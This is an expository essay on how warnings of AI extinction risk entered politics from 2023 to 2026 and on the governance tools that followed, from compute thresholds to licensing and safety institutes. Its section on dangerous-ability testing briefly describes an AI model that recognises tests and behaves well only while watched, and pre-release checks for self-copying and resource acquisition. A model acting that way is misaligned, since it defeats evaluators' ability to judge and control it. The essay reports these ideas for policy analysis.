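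| Text | Organiser | Signers | Worst outcome named | Request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 22 March | Future of Life Institute | 31,810 in the end, few from leading AI companies | Losing control of civilisation | A six-month halt, then new regulators |
| *TIME* article, 29 March | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Yudkowsky alone | Death of everyone on Earth | An indefinite worldwide halt, by force if necessary |
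| Extinction statement, 30 May | Center for AI Safety | Over 350 at first, including the heads of three leading AI companies | Extinction | That the world make the risk a priority |
| Bletchley Declaration, 1 November | British government | 28 countries and the EU | "Catastrophic" harm | Research, cooperation and more meetings |

### From the pause letter to Bletchley

Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the pause letter after consulting Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several other organisations, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Other signers first saw the text when the institute invited them to sign. The institute could draw on Buterin's large gift of 2021, and Reuters reported that the EU's lobbying register listed the Musk Foundation as the institute's main funder. Musk signed the letter, although he had incorporated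 his own AI company earlier that month.

The letter asks whether we should let machines spread propaganda and take all the jobs, and only then whether we should build "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". It does not use the word "extinction". Its first footnote cites "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", but if the institute hoped this would win over AI ethics researchers, it failed. Gebru, Bender and their co-authors replied that the letter fed the hype about AI and ignored the people companies were already exploiting.

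Fortune (2023) reported on 29 March that the letter also asked governments to fund safety research, make companies liable for harm, and impose a moratorium if the companies would not stop. It added that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not yet commented. None of the three paused, and no government required them to.

Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In *TIME* he predicted that if anyone built a superhuman AI under present conditions, everybody would die. He wanted governments to agree to shut down all large computing clusters and to be willing to bomb any that broke the agreement. Unlike the letter, this was a full securitizing move, because he described a threat to survival and demanded exceptional measures, but no government accepted it. People laughed when a reporter read his prediction aloud at a White House briefing the day after the article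 appeared.

Geoffrey Hinton announced on 1 May that he had left Google. He had thought machines more intelligent than people were thirty to fifty years away or more, but no longer did. One reason he gave was that thousands of copies of a model can each learn something different and then share it instantly, which people can't do. He said the same day that he had left so he could talk about the dangers without considering the effect on Google. He denied that he had left to criticise the company, which some accounts give as his reason, and said Google had acted very responsibly. He had not signed the March letter, because he thought Chinese researchers would carry on if American ones stopped.

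Bengio's view changed at about the same time. He had expected human-level machines to take decades or longer, but during 2023 he began to estimate five to twenty years. Both men had signed the mild letter of 2015, but neither had made AI risk a main concern.

The extinction statement is a single 22-word sentence saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger told Canadian members of parliament that he initiated it (testimony on openparliament.ca). The Center for AI Safety, one of Open Philanthropy's grantees, published it. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, that the statement was kept short to unite experts who disagreed about particular dangers and remedies. He thought a list of thirty policies would dilute the message.

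Hinton was among the first to see the sentence. It then circulated at the AI companies, where employees signed it, as did Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei. *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (Meyer, 2023) observed that many of the signers had not signed the March letter. The new statement was much easier to sign. As DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* points out, it doesn't say how severe the risk is, how to reduce it, or who should do so. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) does mention present harms such as misinformation, and notes that no leader from Meta signed.

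The center wrote in *Statement on AI Extinction*, an Alignment Forum post, that it hoped to bring the subject "further into the overton window". One commenter found it "nuts" that something so obvious had ever been outside the window. Another complained that the sentence still avoided saying that extinction was at all likely. The reaction in Washington suggests that the window had moved. When reporters asked about the statement, the press secretary who had been asked about Yudkowsky in March answered soberly that the risks of AI had to come first.

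Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, reposted the statement and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this". A week later he announced a summit. On 13 September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the statement to the European Parliament and proposed an international panel on AI like the one on climate change. Sunak quoted the statement in a speech on 26 October, but added that people need not lose sleep over the risk and that Britain would not "rush to regulate".

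The British government organised and paid for the summit, held at Bletchley Park, where Turing and Good had broken codes. The summit's declaration warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models but drops the word "extinction", and it lists bias and privacy among its other concerns. The United States and China both signed the declaration, which was not binding; they might not have signed a binding one. In London that day Kamala Harris, the American vice president, applied the word "existential" to harm suffered by one person. If a faulty algorithm throws an old man off his health plan, she asked, "is that not existential for him?"

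### Better machines, converted scientists or a prepared network

New capabilities explain the timing best. The pause letter named GPT-4 and came eight days after its release, and Hinton and Bengio said that recent models had changed their minds. But OpenAI had finished training the model behind ChatGPT in early 2022, so the change that November was mostly that anyone could try it. Politicians may have been responding more to what their voters were using than to any technical advance.

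Advances in AI also don't explain why politicians talked about extinction. Roose reports that chatbots had made people fear propaganda and the loss of millions of office jobs, which seem more natural worries for someone who has just watched a program write an essay. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, studied the same models and thought the talk of extinction was wrong.

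The scientists' change of mind can explain some of this, but not the March letter, which came before Hinton spoke out. Hinton may well have caused the warmer reception of the May statement, since a warning is hard to dismiss as science fiction when it comes from the man whose methods the companies use. He and Bengio were both reacting to the new models. Neither depended on the safety field's donors, but their change of mind was not wholly separate from its network, since Krueger, who says he had raised the danger at every chance for over a decade, had trained at Bengio's institute in Montreal.

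The network of institutes and donors had people in place and a way of describing the danger. It published a letter within days of GPT-4's release, and Horizon fellows were already working in Congress. But preparation alone does not explain why officials took up the issue in 2023, because much the same people had produced the 2015 letter and the 2017 principles, and governments had done very little about either. Officials adopted the network's description of the danger but not its main proposal, a pause, and the statement they quoted contained no proposal.

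The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) claims that the March letter "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk", and lists what followed: a stronger draft of the EU's AI Act, hearings in Congress and emergency meetings at the White House. All of these also came after the release of ChatGPT, and European governments had been discussing rules for general-purpose models since 2022.

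Two events in one week of May help a little to separate the explanations. On 20 May the G7 leaders, including Sunak, agreed to hold talks on generative AI and suggested copyright, transparency and disinformation as topics. On 24 May Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, and his office's account of the meeting included "existential threats" among the risks discussed. AI had not become more capable in those four days, so the contrast fits the view that capable machines got AI onto the agenda while the people at each meeting influenced which dangers they discussed. This is only one suggestive case, because diplomats negotiate such communiqués well in advance. The 24 May meeting also means that Sunak had heard about extinction from company heads six days before the statement appeared.

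### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many people in AI ethics thought that the new agenda set back their own. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs this objection from editorials, blog posts and interviews. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so the paper comes partly from the side being criticized, but it sets out its steps clearly enough for readers to check them.

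Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects, and the second is that anything with those effects distracts from the harm that AI does today. If both are true, talk of existential risk distracts from that harm. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

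- **More hype and investment.** Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. They find no evidence that warnings caused this, and think ChatGPT a simpler explanation. That seems right.
- **Executives dominate policy and argue for self-regulation.** They answer that academics and politicians signed the May statement too, and that executives have long dominated policy in other industries. A list of signatures is a poor measure of who dominates, however. The three people who met Sunak on 24 May all ran AI companies.
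- **Companies steer discussion towards the future.** They find little evidence of this, and cite Google's embarrassment in 2024 over biased images from its Gemini model. But in May 2023 Altman and two colleagues proposed an international agency for superintelligence and, in the same post, asked governments to spare less capable models "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". That is close to what the critics allege.
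- **Politicians legislate for the future.** In 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Here the critics' premise looks false, at least for the United States.

Bletchley is a harder case for Swoboda and colleagues. They say a summit on a global problem naturally concentrates on the global part, as climate summits put warming ahead of habitat loss. But habitat loss has its own treaty and summits, and Britain held no comparable event for people refused a job or benefit by an algorithm. More than a hundred organisations and individuals wrote to Sunak to complain that the summit had shut out those most affected.

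The remaining premise links these effects to distraction. Swoboda and colleagues deny that attention is a fixed quantity, and cite evidence that searches for AI ethics and funding for AI ethics organisations held steady or grew as talk of extinction spread. They concede there may be some trade-offs. Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the Berlin organisation AlgorithmWatch, give a reason to expect large ones. Longtermists calculate that even a small chance of extinction outweighs any present harm, so they can't give the two concerns equal weight when dividing a budget. This is a good objection to donors who reason this way, but it has less force against a senator who worries about extinction without having heard of longtermism.

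It is easier to test whether ordinary people are distracted. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments run between February and June 2024 with a total of 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines with short introductions, which were all about existential risks, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or benefits, depending on their group. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

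The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first study that concern rose by 0.18 points. People in the third study thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

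In one result that points the other way, people in the second study who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, so they corrected for the likelihood that a few would look significant by chance. After the correction, the P-value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The effect did not reappear in the larger third study, but that study recruited no Britons, so it can't rule out an effect that exists only in Britain.

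The experiments weigh against the simplest version of the objection, in which reading about one danger makes people care less about another, but they don't test the version that worries most critics. A survey respondent can rate two dangers as serious, while a committee chair with time for only one hearing has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the finding leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Measuring that would mean counting hearings, grants and regulators' staff before and after 2023. The closest measure so far is Silva and Oduro's count of conference papers, in which safety overtook ethics. But safety's share can grow because new people arrive, without anyone leaving ethics.

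### Do the companies profit from fear?

A related charge is that the companies spread the fear on purpose. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) raised the possibility of a marketing ploy on the day of the statement, and the White House adviser David Sacks later made a similar charge against Anthropic. The charge has two versions, which lead to different predictions. One is that companies want strict rules, such as licences, because small competitors can't afford to comply. This would be regulatory capture, in which regulated firms shape the rules for their own benefit. The other is that companies want no strict rules at all, and talk about the distant future to keep legislators away from their current products.

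Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, published by AlgorithmWatch, argues for the latter. He begins with the American cigarette makers who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. AI companies, he says, found something new:

1. In early 2023 politicians were discussing documented harms, and laws such as the AI Act threatened profits.
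2. Executives announced that AI might end civilisation.
3. Present harms looked small by comparison, and the makers of AI seemed the only people able to control it.
4. Politicians then praised voluntary rules and weakened binding ones.

His main example is von der Leyen, who quoted the extinction statement and seconds later praised voluntary rules that American companies had helped to design. He doubts there was a secret meeting and thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked.

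Several details of Kayser-Bril's account don't fit the record. He attributes the May statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who signed it but did not organise it. He treats the March letter as an industry manoeuvre, though a non-profit wrote it and the companies whose work it would have paused mostly did not take part. He says that von der Leyen pushed to weaken the AI Act "a few months later", but the Commission proposed its main cuts in November 2025, two years after her speech. In between, the EU added duties for the most capable models, the opposite of what the strategy was supposed to achieve. He also says that American government documents from 2016 never list societal collapse among the risks of AI, but a White House report that October mentioned superintelligent machines that could leave people "extinct at worst", and advised that the idea should have little effect on policy.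 His broader point still holds, because officials in 2016 had heard the argument and set it aside.

The companies' lobbying is the best evidence about their motives. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate to introduce licensing for AI. Later that month he threatened to pull OpenAI out of Europe if the AI Act went too far, but he soon softened the threat. *TIME* then reported that OpenAI had privately urged European officials in 2022 not to treat its general-purpose models as high-risk. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a California bill that would have required safety tests for the largest models and made developers liable for catastrophes. Anthropic gave an amended version lukewarm support, and Newsom vetoed the bill.

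This counts heavily against the idea that the industry as a whole wanted strict rules to keep out competitors. It fits Kayser-Bril's version better, since a company that wants people to fear AI but doesn't want new laws would sign a sentence with no demands in it and then fight a binding bill. But the California bill is also a problem for his version, because the political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it. The fear had led to a binding proposal that the companies had to spend money to defeat.

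Meta also fits the distraction argument poorly. Few companies had more to lose from rules on privacy and misinformation, and so more to gain from a distraction, yet Meta's leaders did not sign and its chief AI scientist ridiculed the warnings. Some executives also believed AI was dangerous before they had a motive to say so. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Müller and Spielkamp argue that, whether or not anyone is sincere, extinction is a convenient risk for a company to discuss because preparing for it costs nothing this year. That is true of the May statement but not of the March letter, which would have stopped the companies' most important work at once.

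The philosopher Jürgen Habermas held that anyone who makes a serious assertion claims that it is true, that it is right to make it, and that they mean it. He argued that listeners can challenge each claim separately. Most of the argument about motives is about whether the signatories meant what they signed. Proof that Altman signed cynically would be a reason to ignore his signature, but it would not be evidence about whether the 22-word statement was true or whether Hinton meant it.

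### What the academic papers assume

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) studied the reasoning about existential and catastrophic AI risk in peer-reviewed work. They searched two large databases, Scopus and Web of Science, in September 2024 and found 233 entries on the subject. After removing duplicates and papers that barely discussed it, they kept 81, and at least two of the three researchers read each one.

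They found that many of the papers define AI by its competition with people, and that a good number assume machines will become conscious without explaining how. Estimates of dates and probabilities are common, and make guesses look precise. Almost none of the papers discuss what advanced AI would depend on, such as chips, electricity, investment and the companies that own the data centres. This last finding is the most useful because governments could intervene in those areas.

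The sample limits what can be concluded from this, because much of the technical work on AI safety appears at conferences, on company websites and on forums, which the databases cover patchily or not at all. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that they missed some views, but they mainly mean those of critics. They also tend to report "many" or "almost no" papers instead of counts, so a reader can't tell whether twenty of the 81 papers have a given weakness or seventy do.

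The paper concludes that the scenarios are closer to "wishful worries" than to a priority for policymakers. A review of published arguments can show that those arguments are poor, but better ones may exist elsewhere. The paper's claim that these ideas already steer policy rests on examples in its introduction, including von der Leyen's speech and the California bill, rather than on the 81 papers it reviews. In one example, it credits Marc Andreessen with helping to move existential risk to the centre of American policymaking, although he is one of the best-known opponents of the idea.

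## Where the policy options came from

The extinction statement of May 2023 contained no policy proposals, so officials who wanted to act on it had to look elsewhere. Two papers from the middle of that year supplied many of the measures. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), published in May, described how to test AI models for dangerous abilities. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), published in July, proposed safety standards, reporting duties and possibly licences for the most capable models. Seven people co-wrote both papers. Eric Horvitz, who had convened the AAAI's sceptical panel in 2008, also co-wrote the second.

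The May paper had 21 authors, 13 of whom worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Markus Anderljung worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which had grown out of Allan Dafoe's group at Oxford and had Open Philanthropy as one of its main funders. Few people outside the companies knew how the largest models behaved, so officials could hardly have got such advice from people with no stake in it. But we can check which parts of the proposals governments and companies adopted and which they dropped.

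| Instrument | Usual comparison | Strongest early demand | Adopted by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Drug trials, crash tests | Outside approval of risky training runs | Tests that companies mostly run or invite |
| Scaling policies | Biosafety levels | A pause when safeguards fall behind | Policies that companies write and can rewrite |
| Compute thresholds | Uranium enrichment | A trigger for licences | A trigger for reports and risk assessments |
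| Licences | Aviation, medicines, banking | Permission before training or release | No such law in the United States or the EU |
| Safety institutes | Britain's vaccine taskforce | Independent government expertise | Institutes with no power to block a release |
| International agency | Nuclear inspectors | Inspections and binding limits | A scientific panel and regular meetings |
| Moratorium | Human cloning | A worldwide halt | Nothing binding |

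### Tests for dangerous abilities

Shevlane and colleagues wrote about harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. They wanted developers to find out what a model can do and, separately, whether it is inclined to do harm. They listed nine dangerous abilities, including breaking into computer systems, helping to make weapons, manipulating people and building other AI systems. As a rule of thumb, they suggested that developers assume the model is misused or has bad aims, and then ask whether its abilities would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

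They compared such tests with those for food, drugs, airliners and cars. The comparison breaks down if a model can tell a test from real use, which is another entry on their list. Unlike a car in a crash test, such a model could behave well during testing and differently in use, which Bostrom called the treacherous turn.

Testing of this kind had already begun. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, it let a team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) check whether the model could copy itself and acquire money and computers. The team concluded that it couldn't. Paul Christiano had founded ARC, a non-profit, and Open Philanthropy had supported it. The team later became a separate organisation, METR.

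Governments took up the tests quickly. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 made developers of the largest models share their safety test results, and the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them. Shevlane and colleagues had suggested that a regulator or outside auditor might one day have to approve a risky training run. Neither measure required such approval, so the company still usually decides what to do about a bad result.

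The paper also left out "structural risks", which depend on how AI interacts with the economy and politics, because testing a model reveals little about them. That limit is sensible for a paper about testing, but officials who base policy on the tests can easily overlook harms that no test of a single model would detect, such as a few companies controlling most of the market.

### Policies that companies write for themselves

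In September 2023 the ARC team proposed the "responsible scaling policy". Under it, a company would say in advance which abilities would be too dangerous for its current safeguards, and would stop if a model acquired them before the safeguards improved. Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea and defended it in public. Anthropic, where his wife was president, published the first such policy the same month.

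Anthropic's policy set out AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. Each higher level required stronger security and stricter controls on use, and Anthropic promised to pause training if it could not meet the requirements in time. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul the same month, sixteen companies each promised to publish one.

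A conditional promise is easier to agree on than an immediate pause, because people who think the danger is decades away expect to give up nothing by making it. Its weakness is that the company decides for itself whether the condition has been met. Biosafety rules add government oversight to laboratories' own judgment. Anderljung and colleagues describe how American laboratories that keep certain dangerous agents must register with the government, follow its handling rules and submit to inspections.

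The policies also cover a narrow set of harms. Silva and Oduro observe that the policies converge on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and that most contain no trigger for racial or other discrimination. They found two exceptions, which show that companies can include such a trigger. The chipmaker NVIDIA includes "unlawful discrimination at scale", which leads to a mandatory ethics review, and the AI company Cohere includes discriminatory results in ordinary use.

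Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026. It introduced safety roadmaps and regular risk reports, and it dropped the promise to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It reasoned that a careful company that stops alone may only give the lead to a careless one. Altman had used a similar argument for founding OpenAI in 2015, and Anthropic could have used it in 2023, when it made its promise, but by 2026 the promise had probably become much harder to keep.

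California had meanwhile passed a law, in September 2025, requiring the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. The developers still choose most of what their frameworks contain. The state can penalize a company for violating its framework, but not for weakening the framework beforehand.

### Counting operations

To apply a rule only to the most capable models, a regulator needs a way to identify them. Anderljung and colleagues suggested in an appendix that a law might cover any general-purpose model trained with more than some amount of computing, "for example, 10²⁶" operations. They did not argue for that figure over any other. Biden's executive order used the same figure less than four months later.

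The threshold may not have come from the paper, because 10²⁶ was also the next round number above the training compute of the largest models of the time. We know more about who helped draft the order. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), the Republican senator Ted Cruz cites Politico's report that RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for the section containing the threshold. He adds that the order included all six recommendations a RAND official had made to Congress. RAND described its contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions.

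Cruz exaggerates in presenting the order as a plan to censor Americans, since the section he attacks mainly requires companies to test their models and report on them. He also calls Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of the AI companies, though most of its money came from Moskovitz. Cruz made similar complaints about AI specialists on loan to federal agencies, and the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* cautions that officials' ties to a think tank don't show that its donors dictated their opinions. But the evidence about RAND is stronger than for most such ties, because it concerns who wrote the drafts.

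The quantity in the order is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. For most language models a good approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) it processes in training. The 6 is there because each token takes about two operations per parameter to process, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. For a model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens, this gives

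6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ operations.

This model's total is nine times the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵. It is 10% below the American threshold, which it would cross if it were trained on 34 trillion tokens. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and N counts only the ones used. If this model used 50 billion parameters per token, its total would be 9 × 10²⁴, just under the European threshold, though its file would be the same size.

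A developer above the EU's threshold has to notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. The American order required developers to notify the government of their training plans, describe their security and share test results. It set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no publicly known model had reached the general threshold of 10²⁶ when Biden signed the order. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

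In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), written at GovAI, Heim and Koessler explain why regulators liked training compute as a countable measure. A company can estimate it before training begins, but can test a model's abilities only once the model exists. A company that cuts its compute to stay below the threshold will usually also get a weaker model. The cloud provider that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing the developer's data or design.

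Large training runs are also hard to hide. By Heim and Koessler's figures, one Nvidia A100 chip performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed, so training the model in the example would take 20,000 of them about 24 weeks. At their estimate of $70 million for 10²⁶ operations, the computing alone would cost about $63 million. The rule doesn't affect a start-up or university that can't spend that much.

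But regulators care about risk, and compute is only loosely related to it. More compute generally lowers a model's error on its training task, lower error generally brings more abilities, and more abilities can bring more danger, but each step has exceptions. Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They recommend using it only to decide which models deserve a closer look, much as the EU uses a threshold of 45 million users to identify very large online platforms. They think most AI rules, including those on bias, shouldn't depend on compute at all.

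Developers can also improve a model after the main training run. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, though they usually require about 1% of the compute used in the original run. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, below both thresholds, might then perform like one trained with 4.5 × 10²⁵ to 1.8 × 10²⁶. The EU also counts the operations used for these improvements, but they add little to the total even when they improve performance substantially.

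*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes a further gap. Many newer models give better answers when they use more computing on each question, so a model below the threshold can perform like one above it. This has limits, since an old model may be unable to make good use of 100,000 times as much computing. Counting this computing toward the threshold would be awkward, because the same model would then fall above or below it depending on how someone used the model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one and gets similar abilities for much less.

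A fixed line can also become too high or too low over time. Better algorithms let developers build dangerous models with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. But the training compute of notable models has been growing about fourfold a year, enough to go from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ in about 20 months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that by the end of 2028, 165 models will exceed the European line and 81 will exceed the American one. This growth is a reason to raise the line. The 1990s limit on computer exports also became too low as computers improved.

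Sara Hooker, then head of Cohere's research lab, concluded in 2024 that fixed thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She is a listed author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, which had warned that being listed did not imply agreement with all of it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) counters that compute and cost may be "the only tenable proxy available" until governments can evaluate models well themselves, and that making a company register a harmless model does little damage. This is a convincing argument for a duty to register but would be a poor one for banning every model above the threshold, because each harmless model banned by mistake would be a real loss.

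### Licences and safety institutes

The lawyer Andrew Tutt had proposed "an FDA for algorithms" in 2016, named after the American agency that approves medicines. Anderljung and colleagues also drew comparisons with aviation, power generation and banking. They considered requiring one licence to release a model and another to develop it, since thieves might steal a dangerous model before its release. Their precedent for the development licence was experimental aircraft, which need a certificate even for test flights.

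They thought licences were justified only for activities with a real chance of large-scale harm, and were possibly excessive for the models of 2023. They also warned that licences could concentrate power in the companies that held them, and that a regulator that depended on those companies for expertise might end up serving their interests. In their acknowledgements they thanked Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, but also Jeremy Howard, who became a prominent critic of licensing.

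*Certified Safe* (2024) records how much support licensing had in Washington. Altman and Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, both argued for it before the Senate, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included it in a bipartisan framework in September 2023, but Congress did not enact it. One difficulty is that a general-purpose model has no fixed use and no agreed pass mark, whereas a drug regulator approves a medicine for particular illnesses and can compare it with a placebo.

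China did introduce a form of approval in August 2023. Companies there must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering many chatbots to the public, largely so that the state can control what the chatbots say. So governments can require approval for AI, but their aim may not be to prevent catastrophe.

The idea returned to Washington in 2026 from an unlikely source, the Trump White House. According to the advocacy group Encode, it considered an order requiring government tests and approval before release, after officials became alarmed at new models' ability to find security flaws. Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, said companies would have to prove such models safe, "just like an FDA drug". By late May Trump had not signed the order. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reports that David Sacks and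 Mark Zuckerberg played a key role in lobbying against it.

Governments were more willing to employ their own experts. In 2021 Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed that governments regularly measure what AI systems can do, so that they would depend less on what companies told them. Tallinn had donated to the Centre and invested in Anthropic. In April 2023 the British government set aside £100 million for an AI taskforce modelled on the one that had bought COVID vaccines. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, and the United States announced its own institute during the Bletchley summit.

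These institutes came closer to the original proposal than any other instrument did, perhaps because the proposal had asked for so little power. They tested models by agreement with companies, and neither could stop a release. National Review's *How the Biden-Harris Administration Created an Unlawful AI Regulatory Agency* (2024), an opinion article, objected that Congress had never authorised the American institute, and that AI companies were now asking Congress to write it into law. The article took this request as a sign that industry had captured the institute. The request could also mean that companies simply liked free expert testing from a body that couldn't punish them. The complaint about authority was stronger, because a president can reshape what an earlier president set up without Congress. Both countries renamed their institutes in 2025.

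### Nuclear inspectors for AI

I. J. Good had wanted the United Nations to control the first ultraintelligent machine. In May 2023, Altman and two colleagues proposed an agency more like the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Their agency would inspect the most advanced AI projects and could limit how fast they grew. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said in June that he favoured the idea.

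*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* compares AI chips with uranium in an appendix. Uranium is dangerous only after enrichment, which requires large and expensive plants, and advanced AI likewise requires large and expensive data centres. Inspectors could track chips by serial number from the factory to the data centre, as they track uranium from the mine. Chips may even be easier to control at the source, because some steps in their production depend on a single company, whereas each type of equipment that nuclear exporters restrict has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

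The appendix also explains where the comparison fails. Chips aren't radioactive, so border guards can't detect them with instruments. Knowing how to design a bomb is little use without uranium, but anyone who obtains a trained model's parameters has the finished product, and running it takes far less computing than training it took.

The politics of an AI agency may be harder still. The IAEA opened in 1957, after an American plan to put dangerous nuclear facilities under international ownership had failed. Most of its inspections take place in countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, and the five recognised nuclear powers are largely exempt. Exempting the leading AI powers would defeat an AI agency's purpose, because it would have to start with the United States and China.

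In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual meeting of governments. This arrangement resembles the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change much more than the IAEA, because the panel can report evidence to governments but has no right to inspect data centres.

### From a pause to a prohibition

In 2000, Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* that people should give up research on some technologies, including robots that could copy themselves. For many years, few of those most worried about AI agreed.

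The 2023 pause letter compared a halt with the restrictions on human cloning. By then, the people asking for a halt had an institute with a large endowment. Volunteers founded a protest group, PauseAI, that spring. MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, concluded that its research would not succeed in time and turned to campaigning for a worldwide halt. In September 2025, Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argued for the halt in a bestselling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

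Campaigners also began to work out how a halt might operate. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) bases a halt on compute thresholds, which regulators could revise quickly as algorithms improved. It rejects capability tests as the main trigger because no set of tests can cover every risk. This goes against the advice of Heim and Koessler, who had defended compute thresholds but only as a first filter before such tests.

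On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. More than 800 people signed at first, including Hinton, Bengio, Steve Bannon (once Trump's chief strategist), Susan Rice (a former national security adviser to Barack Obama), and Prince Harry. More than 100,000 people later added their names, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not sign.

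The new statement called for a long ban on something nobody had yet built, whereas the pause letter had asked companies to stop work they were already doing. It named no threshold or enforcer. This probably made it easier to sign, since someone could support it and still want chatbots to keep improving. The institute also published a survey of 2,000 American adults in which 64% said nobody should build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever build it. An advocacy group chose the wording, and few respondents had probably thought much about the drawbacks of such a ban.

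In 2026, American legislators introduced bills to ban superintelligence. These bills are better evidence that the Overton window had moved than public support or famous signatures, which don't place a proposal inside it. However, no government had adopted a moratorium by October of that year.

### What stayed at the margins

None of these seven instruments was designed to change who owns AI companies, what data they may use, or how much say employees have in their employers' use of AI. People had proposed measures on all three, and governments had tried some of them.

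Public ownership survives mostly as access to public computers. The United States, Britain and the EU have all funded computing for researchers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* warns that if governments instead hand out credits for commercial cloud services, they may strengthen the largest providers. In September 2025 Swiss public universities released Apertus, a language model trained on a public supercomputer. With 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, it took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which is below the EU's threshold and far less than the leading companies use.

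Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, was a powerful advocate for antitrust. In January 2024 the commission began examining investments by Microsoft, Amazon and Google in OpenAI and Anthropic. It published a report a year later but did not try to undo the investments. Britain's competition authority decided in March 2025 that it had no grounds to investigate Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger.

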